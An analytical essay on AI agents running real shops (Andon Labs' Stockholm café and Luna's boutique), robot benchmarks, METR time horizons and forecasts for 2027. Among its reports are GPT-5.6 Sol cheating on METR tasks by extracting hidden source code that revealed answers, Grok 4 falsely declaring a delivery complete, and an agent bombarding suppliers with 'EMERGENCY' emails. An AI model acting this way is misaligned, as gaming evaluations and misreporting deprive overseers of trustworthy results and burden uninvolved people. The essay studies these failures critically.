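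The kitchen orders were worse. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The staff put the strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk, on a shelf that customers could see and called it the Hall of Shame.

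Bread orders went wrong more often. On some days Mona ordered far too much, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window. She told Brooks that when an old order drops out of it, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

That could explain the napkins and the surplus bread, but not the eggs. Even with a perfect memory of its orders, Mona could have bought food the café couldn't cook, because it also needed to check its plans against what was in the kitchen. The tomatoes are a third kind of mistake, in which the agent solved the stated problem (spoilage) without considering what the tomatoes were for. A table of past orders would fix the first kind, and an inventory of the kitchen's equipment might fix the second if the agent consulted it. Avoiding the third depends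 more on the model's judgement.

Some of these errors also affected people outside the business. Mona often followed a mistaken order with several emails to the supplier headed "EMERGENCY", asking to cancel or change it. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objects that neither the suppliers nor the police had agreed to take part in an experiment, and thinks a human should check any message that affects other people. This is a good objection, but such checks would make the trial less informative about autonomy, because a human could fix Mona's mistakes without the results showing it. The emails are also a practical risk for an owner, since a small bakery that gets a panicked one every week may stop delivering.

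Mona sometimes wrote to the baristas outside working hours, which is discouraged in Swedish workplaces. They seem to have taken it calmly. One of them, Kajetan Grzelczak, told Brooks that the "middle bosses" are the ones who should worry about their jobs.

The café took in about 44,000 kronor, or $4,659, in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS. On 11 May, Brooks put total sales since the mid-April opening at a little over $5,700. If both figures are right and the second was up to date, sales fell from over $300 a day to perhaps $100 after the first two weeks. But the second figure may have been several days old, so the drop could be much smaller.

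By then less than $5,000 of the original money remained. If the sales went into the same account, Mona had spent about $22,000. Much of that went on one-time setup costs, but $5,000 was very little to cover wages, rent and ingredients until trade picked up. A café without a parent company would have been close to failing after one month.

### A rough profit-and-loss account

Andon Market is open 56 hours a week, according to its home page. Paying one person Johnson's rate of $24 an hour to work all those hours would cost about $5,800 a month.

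| Monthly item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $7,500 | Bloomberg |
| Wages | About $5,800 | One person on every shift at $24 an hour |
| Payroll taxes, insurance, utilities, card fees | Missing | |
| The AI model | Missing | SFGate: far more than revenue |
| Andon Labs' time | Missing | |
| Cost of goods | About 65% of sales | Luna's target margin |
| Sales | Missing | |
| **Sales needed to cover rent and wages** | **About $38,000** | $13,300 divided by 0.35 |

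The shop therefore has to sell about $1,250 of goods a day before it pays for anything in the missing rows. If each customer spends $25, that means 50 customers a day, or roughly one every ten minutes. Luna would need to sell four tungsten cubes a day, at a profit of $63 each, just to pay the rent.

Bloomberg reported that, by Luna's accounting, the shop had to make about $500 a day to break even. That figure makes sense as profit on goods, since rent and one worker's wages come to about $440 a day. Sales of $500 would not be enough, because at Luna's margins they would yield $175 in profit, which is less than the rent.

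The shop's actual sales are harder to determine. It had lost about $13,000 by late April. LobsterBlog gives its balance in mid-August as $61,186, and SFGate put it at about $60,000 in September. The Hustle reported that the shop was "down $62k" after four months, but it probably mistook the remaining balance for the loss. On these figures, the balance fell by about $26,000 between late April and mid-August, or about $7,000 a month.

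If the rent and wages come out of Luna's budget, the shop must have made about $6,300 a month after the cost of the goods. At a margin of 35%, that implies sales of roughly $18,000 a month, or $590 a day, which is nearly half of what the shop needs. This would be a respectable start, but the remaining cash would last until about May 2027, with nearly two years left on the lease.

Alternatively, Andon Labs may pay the rent and wages separately. It signed the lease and is the legal employer, and Bloomberg describes the $100,000, which it mentions after the lease, as money to run the store. In that case the whole business loses about $20,000 a month, and its sales may not even cover what Luna spends on stock and other purchases.

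The second reading seems somewhat more likely. The AI would have to cost far more than $18,000 a month for SFGate to be right on the first reading, while a simulated year of vending with GPT-6 Astra, one of the more expensive models to run, costs $810. A real shop has cameras, phone calls and constant messages, but it would take a lot of them to make up that difference. The balance also fell by only about $1,000 between August and September, less than a week's rent. That is weaker evidence, since news of the dismissal may have brought in customers and SFGate's figure is a round number.

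On either reading, the shop was losing money in August. The $100,000 could not cover the full lease, since three years' rent comes to $270,000.

### What Luna's losses can show

New shops often lose money in their first year whoever runs them, so the losses alone are weak evidence of how well Luna managed the shop. Nobody opened a second boutique nearby with a human manager and the same budget for comparison. Andon Labs also chose the premises, and the rent is the largest known cost. An experienced shopkeeper who worked out that the site needed $1,250 of sales a day might have declined the lease, an option Luna did not have.

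The shop also had publicity that an ordinary boutique doesn't get. Its home page advertises coverage by the New York Times, USA Today and NBC News. Luna said in April that some customers came out of curiosity, and that novelty would not sustain a three-year lease. An AI-run shop without press coverage would probably sell less. Barmann writes that the store has no clear purpose beyond marketing for Andon Labs, which is a bit harsh, since the company did publish its agents' failures in some detail. But Andon Labs makes its money by testing models for AI developers, so appearing on the front page of the New York Times may be worth the shop's loss of $20,000 a month.

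The individual decisions are better evidence than the balance because a reader can judge them without another shop for comparison. A competent café owner would not buy 120 eggs without a way to cook them, and few managers would forget a lateness policy while a worker arrived late for most of their shifts. Andon Labs could test this cheaply by giving ten experienced shop managers the messages, rotas and sales figures that Luna had in a given week and asking each what they would do next. If most would also have allowed the lateness to continue for weeks, Luna's failure would look much more ordinary.

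Optimists can reasonably object to the choice of models. Sonnet 4.6 was not the strongest model available in April, and none of the three models that reports connect with Luna has ever led Vending-Bench 2, the company's own ranking of how well models run a simulated business. The recent leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, might remember the handbook and stop reordering products that don't sell.

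The leading models might also order the eggs, since the simulated machine doesn't test whether an agent knows what is in a kitchen. Andon Labs already has the lease, staff and customers it needs to check. It could leave one of these models in charge for three months, without changing the model or its instructions, and publish every occasion on which someone overruled it. The Hustle reports that the company has no plans for a chain of shops, so even a good result would come from a single site.

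## The physical work: shelves, tills and robots

Andon Market would still need its clerks if the best model of 2027 replaced Luna, because someone has to unpack the deliveries and fill the shelves. That work can wait a few hours, so one person visiting a vending machine for an hour a day can restock it, count what is left and wipe it down. But a shop that people walk around in needs someone there whenever it is open, because a smashed jar or a shoplifter has to be dealt with immediately.

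Unless that person also checks the shelves, an error in the stock records may never be noticed. Suppose the records list six jars of honey, the agent reorders when the count falls to four, and a thief takes all six. The shop has no honey left to sell, so the count stays at six and the agent never reorders. After a few weeks without a sale, it may conclude that customers no longer want honey. Better reasoning helps little here unless it leads the agent to ask someone to look at the shelf.

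Cameras help only if the model understands the pictures. Most of the mistakes that leading models made on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions were caused by images. Andon Labs' founders also discussed with Latent Space why models still misunderstand physical rooms.

### A language model in charge of a robot

Some robot companies split control of a robot between two models. A language model plans, for example deciding where to go and whether to wait for someone. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and instructions into movements. An AI shopkeeper could take over the planning. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models plan, using a small wheeled robot without arms so that no VLA was needed.

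Andon Labs tested how well AI models could control a robot that had to bring someone butter. Each model tried the whole delivery and five separate parts of it, five times each. Three people also steered the robot through a web page, with the same tools as the models and without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

| Task | Average of six models | Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
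| Find the delivered packages | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Identify the bag likely to contain butter | 43% | 40% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in stages of up to four metres | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 27% | 40% | 100% |
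| All tasks | 27% | 40% | 95% |

The models were worst at the tasks that involved a person. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and left for its charging dock six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. A shop robot that did this would frustrate the people working with it.

The scoring was harsh in treating an unfinished check the same as a wrong answer, since most owners would prefer a robot that checks. Claude Opus 4.1 tentatively picked the right bag, but turned too far while trying to get a better look, got lost and failed. Stairs were a more serious problem. A model drove the robot down them until the researchers told it that it had wheels. Later, a model moved the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, steered badly and drove it over the edge.

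These were 2025 models, and Anthropic reported in July 2026 that newer ones were substantially better at turning what they see into suitable actions. Its tests also support dividing the work between a language model and a controller already trained to move the robot. Language models could complete real tasks when they supervised such a controller, but mostly failed when they had to drive the robot's joints themselves. Repeating Butter-Bench with the leading models of late 2026 would be a cheap way to check whether they now wait for the customer.

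### What 96% means for a shelf

The best result from a real workplace comes from a car factory. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest VLA on 10 November. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial of it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 humanoid robots picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers, succeeding 96% of the time. The VLA moved the arms and hands while a second model tracked the workflow.

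DeepMind called this a proof of concept and did not disclose the number of attempts, the duration or the speed of the line, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The number of attempts matters a lot because even if the robots succeeded 48 times in 50, their true success rate could be from about 86% to 99%.

Suppose a robot really does place each item correctly 96% of the time, and has to fill a shelf with 200 items. It will get eight wrong on average, and its chance of a perfect shelf is 0.96^200, or about 1 in 3,500. If it can try again after a failure, the results change completely:

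| Attempts allowed per item | Items still wrong, on average | Chance of a perfect shelf |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 in 3,500 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.013 | 99% |

The table assumes that the robot detects every failure, can still reach the item, and is no more likely to fail on the second try. The last assumption is doubtful. If half the failures involve packets that the robot can't grip at all, four items per shelf will be left for a person however often it retries, though handling them would take only a minute or two.

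Breakages are worse, because retrying adds to the mess. If one failure in ten breaks something, the shop gets about four broken items for every five shelves. Robots also find sweeping up difficult. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that in DeepMind's own tests, Gemini Robotics 2.5 swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, up from 0% for the earlier model. A 96% success rate may therefore be good enough for tins of soup but not for bottles of wine.

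The factory figure could also understate the robots' accuracy. If each attempt meant filling a container with ten brackets, a 96% success rate per container would imply 99.6% per bracket. A robot that accurate would get less than one item per shelf wrong on the first try.

However, brackets are a narrow range of stock. When DeepMind's previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, had to pick up objects more generally, it succeeded 76.3% of the time from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Repetitive work suits robots much better. In a package-sorting contest described by the website Live in the Future, a robot from the company Figure averaged 2.83 seconds per package and a human worker averaged 2.79. The robots kept sorting after the worker went home with a sore forearm.

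### General-purpose models at the controls

A small shop can't pay engineers to train a robot for every new product, so it matters whether a general-purpose model can control an unfamiliar robot and work out what to do. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this in simulation with a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

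GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. Every model also walked the robot to its goal every time. In the other six tasks, Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes (35%).

Those six tasks are closer to shop work, since they include carrying a box to a shelf, pouring water and loading a dishwasher. Across 90 dishwasher episodes, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and no model ever finished with a piece of laundry in the washing machine. So the 61% figure is a poor guide to how the robot would do in a stockroom.

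Tests on real robots show the same mix of rapid progress and frequent failure. The robotics company XDOF tests models on a two-armed robot, with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time in November, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was the first model to spread out a T-shirt, after 143 failed attempts by other models. On a real robot arm, Astra leads with a score of 79, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) notes that the testers are already adding harder tasks.

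The creator of a household challenge for humanoid robots told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*) that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with vision and simple grippers. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but a robot could learn both tasks from enough demonstrations. Someone still has to give those demonstrations, often hundreds for one task.

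Cost is a bigger obstacle than these success rates suggest. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the top language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark, taking about 30 minutes and $115 in computing per completed task. A clerk paid $24 an hour costs $12 for the same half hour. Playground calculates that if the pace of progress since September continues for another year, the model would finish nine in ten, in about three minutes and for $12 each. Three minutes of the clerk's time costs $1.20, so the robot would still cost ten times as much, excluding hardware.

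That projection is also shaky because it extends three months of progress over a year, and much of that progress came from two models released within eight days of each other. At the slower pace of the past two years, the model would finish only about a quarter of the hardest tasks by late 2027. A robot trained for one job should be much cheaper to run, but the owner would still need a person for the other jobs.

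### Robots already in shops

Since 2022, the Tokyo start-up Telexistence has put restocking robots in the back rooms of more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson convenience stores in Japan. People watch over the robots, and when one drops a can, someone may put on a virtual-reality headset and use joysticks to recover the can, as Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines* describes.

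About 60 people in Manila, each paid $250 to $315 a month, monitor the robots and step in about 4% of the time, according to a 2025 Rest of World report summarised in Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*. Their wages come to $50 to $63 per robot per month. The monitoring runs day and night, so if they work three equal shifts, each person would watch about 15 robots. If each robot needed help for 4% of its working time, helping all 15 would take 60% of that person's shift.

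This is probably the best evidence that a robot with a 4% failure rate can be useful in a shop. It also shows how slowly the last few per cent of failures may disappear. When FamilyMart adopted the robots, Telexistence told the South China Morning Post that they worked without human help 98% of the time. The two figures may measure different things, but they don't suggest that the robots needed less help by 2025.

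Telexistence is now developing humanoids to scan goods, pack bags and pick items from shelves. *Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store*, a post by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes an experiment with a new control model for them, timed for a demonstration in May 2026. The best version picked a block of the right colour in 45% of simulated attempts. A version trained on recordings from the real robot succeeded in 0% of attempts in the simulator, largely because the real and simulated robots' joints didn't match. For picking up bottles at the till, the team measured only how closely the planned movements followed a human operator's, not how often the robot grasped the bottle.

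Amazon's checkout-free shops are an older example of automation that relied on people. Cameras and shelf sensors tracked what customers took, and the system charged them after they walked out. In April 2024 the technology news outlet The Information reported that about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022 had needed human reviewers. Amazon disputed this, saying that the reviewers mostly labelled data to improve the system and checked only a small minority of purchases. The two accounts may partly describe the same work, since labelling a sale for training also involves looking at it.

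The difference affects costs. If people must check 70% of sales, a busier shop needs more of them, and the owner has mostly moved the cashiers' work off site. Labelling for training, by contrast, can shrink as the system improves. Amazon removed the technology from most of its US Fresh supermarkets in 2024 and announced in January 2026 that it would close its Go and Fresh shops, though it kept selling the system to other businesses. Shops close for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence that the technology failed.

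### If the shopkeeper may employ people

A general shop with no staff, either on site or watching remotely, looks very unlikely in 2027. Robots would have to unpack mixed stock, clean up accidents and deal with thieves, and in late 2026 the best general-purpose models still couldn't load a dishwasher. A vending machine or locked cabinet is much more feasible, because a person can do all the physical work in a short daily visit.

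But human owners hire people for physical work too, and it would be odd to hold an AI to a stricter rule. If the agent is allowed to employ staff, its success depends mainly on its decisions, including what it asks them to check. A stock count would then easily find the missing honey. At five seconds for each of 300 products, a clerk could finish the count in 25 minutes, which would cost $10 at Andon Market's top known wage. The agent should schedule the count before opening, so that nobody has to leave the sales floor.

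Staff can also correct the agent's mistakes without anyone recording it, as the baristas in Stockholm did when they refused to cook Mona's eggs. An owner who counted only the developers' interventions would miss these corrections, and might be surprised by how badly the shop ran with a new employee who did whatever the agent asked.

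## What the shop results imply for forecasts about 2027

The best-known forecasts about 2027 are about AI research and hardly mention shops. But the forecasters disagree about how soon AI systems that are good at separate tasks will be able to run a whole operation, and a shop is one of the few places where anyone has tested that.

### Forecasts of very fast progress

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which, during 2027, AI takes over all of a leading AI company's coding, then its research, and becomes superintelligent. When they published it in April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for this to happen. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds, were somewhat later.

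They have since moved their dates both later and earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

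They changed their minds because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the original scenario. Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

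### Forecasts of slower progress

Lunt, a programmer, responded to the scenario in 2025 with *My AI Predictions for 2027*, which predicts, among other things, that AI will not have "meaningful control over the day-to-day operation of companies" by the end of 2027. Lunt thinks language models are good at "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, but bad at the "deep" thinking that produces new ideas. Lunt blames their design, because a model must keep putting its thoughts into words and loses most of its working memory each time.

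Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, replied that he agreed with most of the list as a median forecast, since *AI 2027* had been roughly his 80th percentile for speed. His exceptions included jokes, which he thought AI might already be writing well. Daniel Kokotajlo added that all the writers expected timelines longer than 2027, and asked when Lunt expected a superhuman coder. Lunt said 2050, but called the figure nearly worthless. So in 2025 the two sides disagreed less about 2027 than about the decades after it, but since the November revision they have disagreed about 2027 as well.

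Benjamin Todd's forecasts are harder to classify. In his 2026 essay, he doubted that AI could match an ordinary person at managing a project lasting several days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. He also gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to automate AI research before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that by November Todd was extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research might be almost fully automated by the end of that year. These views are compatible if managing a contractor and doing research are different skills.

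Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, doubts that success on tasks is good evidence of general ability. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that a model can produce the same answer as a person by a different process, and that the difference shows when conditions change. In one experiment they cite, models and people often agreed on how reliable a news source was, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while models answered confidently. The vending agents that assumed a delivery had arrived, and then acted on that assumption, made a similar mistake.

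Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discount AI's proofs of open mathematical problems, because some of those problems were obscure and the proofs mostly recombined known techniques. The objection about obscurity doesn't apply to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a famous problem. Their observation that models depend on people to set tasks and correct the results has held up better, since a mathematician steered that proof and people keep stepping in when the AI-run shops get into trouble.

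### How METR measures time horizons

Much of this dispute is about METR's time horizons. METR first pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, and takes the typical time of those who succeed as the length of each task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists three groups of tasks: short operations on a computer, longer software engineering, and research engineering in machine learning. Models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success at each length:

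P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the task length at which P is 80%. The AI may do the work much faster than a person.

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at 63 minutes. These figures imply a logistic slope (b) of about 0.53, so the model would succeed at 41% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon. Ord's half-life model would predict 25%.

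*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the latest 50% horizon is about 40 hours, or a working week, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon has grown at the same rate since February, when it was 63 minutes, it had reached about four hours by September, when Astra set its record on the simulated vending machine.

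These numbers are rough, and the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In its January revision of the tasks, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

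Cheating is another problem. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts.

Some doublings of task length are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relation between human time and difficulty was close to METR's original assumption.

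### Which predictions have held up so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule. Their numerical predictions are useful because they could be proved wrong. When tdo (2025) posted METR's result for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, commenters quickly pointed out two targets that AI was going to miss, including a score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in software.

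Cautious forecasts have missed too. In January, Cotra forecast that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March she thought that was too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Prediction | Forecaster | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Wrong; 63 minutes in February 2026 |
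| 85% on SWE-bench by August 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Wrong; about 75% |
| AI greatly speeds up AI research | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Ahead of schedule, if METR's estimate is right |
| 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | Cotra | Too low; about 40 hours |
| No important scientific breakthroughs by AI, except by accident | Lunt | Wrong; the Riemann hypothesis |
| Wide agreement that language models have reached a plateau | Lunt | Looks wrong |
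| AI stays on task much longer without supervision | Lunt | Right |
| No useful humanoid robots beyond demonstrations | Lunt | Holding so far |
| No meaningful control of companies' daily operations | Lunt | Disputable |

The outcome in the last row depends on how literally the wording is read. Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff at Andon Market, so Lunt could be said to have lost already. But people at Andon Labs approve the large decisions, and the company runs the shop partly to see what goes wrong. Lunt was presumably thinking of ordinary companies. A fairer test would be whether, by the end of 2027, any owner outside the AI industry has left pricing, ordering and staff to an agent for three months because it was good for business.

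Todd's view of multi-day management still looks about right for shops with real staff and customers, but less so for simulations. The best models now manage a simulated vending machine for a year, which few people would have expected from the agents of early 2025.

### From test tasks to real work

METR's latest results also suggest that long time horizons exaggerate what AI can do in a workplace. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly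 below the bar" a year earlier.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI has published figures for its employees' real tasks. Its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that take two to four hours. This is far below the rate expected from METR's horizons. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours would complete about 95% of three-hour tasks.

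In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the length of task that the best models can complete with 80% success on METR-style tests and in real work inside OpenAI. He puts the METR-style figure for September at 26.7 hours, 133 times the real-work figure, which implies about 12 minutes for real work. The 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from a general index of AI ability, not a METR measurement. Steady growth since February would instead give about four hours, which is still about 20 times the real-work figure.

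Some of the remaining gap may come from the tasks. If more than a fifth of employees' requests are impossible or too vague to complete, no agent can reach 80% success at any task length. Testing humans on the same requests would help greatly in estimating how much of the gap this explains.

AI systems have also fallen short in tests of other kinds of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on paid freelance projects, such as design and video work, and people judge whether a client would accept the result. When the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI launched it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That result predates all the current leading models, so it is more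 useful as a baseline than as a description of AI in late 2026.

### Why coding improves faster than shopkeeping

A programmer can usually check code by running it. AI developers use such checks to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the approaches that worked more likely. Newsroom America attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to this method, which is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

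Almost every decision in a shop takes a long time to test. An agent that runs a set of software tests every five minutes gets 288 results a day, but one that tries each new price for a fortnight gets 26 results a year. Models can also learn from a vast amount of public code and mathematics, whereas few shopkeepers write down why they stopped stocking a product.

A clear goal is only a limited help with daily decisions. Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit, which is easy to measure at the end of the year, but that goal doesn't settle whether to dismiss a worker this week. People who try to fool a shop's agent can also change tactics when they fail, unlike software tests. The journalist who failed to get free snacks from the newspaper's vending machine came back with forged board minutes.

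If this explanation is right, AI should improve quickly at shopkeeping wherever performance is quick and easy to score, and the record score on Vending-Bench 2 did triple in a year. Developers could go further by training agents in simulated shops with persuasive cheats and unreliable staff. The hard part would be making those people realistic enough that what the agents learn also works in real shops.

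How easily work can be checked can't fully explain how well AI systems do it, though. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents did well on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Inference code should be fairly easy to test for correctness and speed, so some work is difficult even when the feedback is good.

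### Extending the Vending-Bench trend

In February 2026, the best average balance on Vending-Bench 2 was $8,018, and the record was rising by $693 a month on a fitted trend. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would reach about $63,000. If that trend continued, closing the gap would take ($63,000 − $8,018) / $693, or about 79 months, until September 2032.

Nine more months of records make that date look too late. The earlier trend implied about $14,300 for November 2026, but Gemini 4 Carbon reached $16,484. A straight line fitted to the six records from November 2025 to November 2026 rises by $917 a month. At that rate, the record would grow from $16,484 to $63,000 in about 51 months, in early 2031.

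On a straight line, the record rises by the same number of dollars each month. If the records grow by a constant percentage instead, the same six scores give a doubling time of just under eight months, and the date moves to early 2028.

| Target | Straight line as of February 2026 | Straight line through six records | Constant percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | October 2028 | Early 2028 | Mid-2027 |
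| $63,000 | September 2032 | Early 2031 | Early 2028 |

The last column has some support from METR's horizons, which also grow by a constant percentage. If applied in February to the records of the previous three months, however, this method would have predicted about $25,000 for November and missed by almost $8,700, while a straight line would have missed by about $2,200. This is a single test based on two early scores, but it suggests that $63,000 is unlikely before 2028.

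The choice of target matters even more. An owner who only wants the business to survive doesn't need $63,000, and the leading models already meet that lower target, finishing their simulated years with a good profit. None of these dates applies directly to a real shop, since the simulated machine has no rent, staff or shoplifters. The record scores also come from whichever model did best, and upgrades have sometimes lowered the score.

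### Does a failing shop count against rapid progress?

The shop results should only slightly lower the probability of very fast AI progress. People who expect such progress mostly expect it in coding and AI research first, so a badly run boutique in 2026 would not have surprised them. Suppose they gave an 80% chance that shop agents would still need frequent human help, and people who expect slow progress gave 95%. Someone who started out undecided between the two views should then lower the probability of fast progress from 50% to 46%.

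The shops are better evidence against the claim that AI can already do whatever a person with a computer can do. Most of Luna's mistakes were in desk work, such as forgetting the attendance policy, which a stronger robot would not have prevented. The shops also count against early forecasts about AI in business, such as Suleyman's guess that an agent might make a million dollars by the summer of 2025.

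The shop trials that sceptics cite also show fast improvement. Anyone who treats the failures as evidence about AI in general should give that improvement some weight too.

### Does a great proof mean a reliable shop is close?

The Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence about shops for a similar reason. Late-2026 models that are good at one kind of work tend to be good at others, but the correlation is loose. Hong names Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the two leading models on Epoch AI's general index of ability, yet Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth on the vending machine test. An earlier Astra model held the vending record in September.

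The optimists' better argument is that if AI can do AI research, it can find ways to improve at everything else, including the dull parts of retail. This could well happen, but probably too late to settle the matter in 2027. A three-month trial has to start by 1 October to finish by the end of the year. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in August, it would have about two months to produce a better shop agent, with little time to learn from real customers. Lifland and colleagues could therefore be entirely right about research in 2027 even if AI-run shops still needed human help at the end of that year.

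### Transforming research while running a poor shop

Research can make use of an unreliable AI system in a way that a shop can't. Researchers can have the system attempt a problem 50 times and keep only the attempt that succeeds, provided they can tell which one it is, but a shop has to pay for all 50 orders that the system places.

Researchers can also supply what the agent lacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. An agent working this way could speed up science a great deal without ever having to notice, unprompted, that something was going wrong. Todd makes a related point about definitions: an AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did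 and still be unable to do most jobs.

An AI that can't reliably run a shop could still be dangerous. Mowshowitz fears that AI will soon speed up its own development until people lose control of it, and thinks this would probably kill everyone. That process requires skill at AI research, so it could begin at a company whose AI still can't run the office vending machine without giving away snacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks is a small example of technical skill combined with little respect for the rules.

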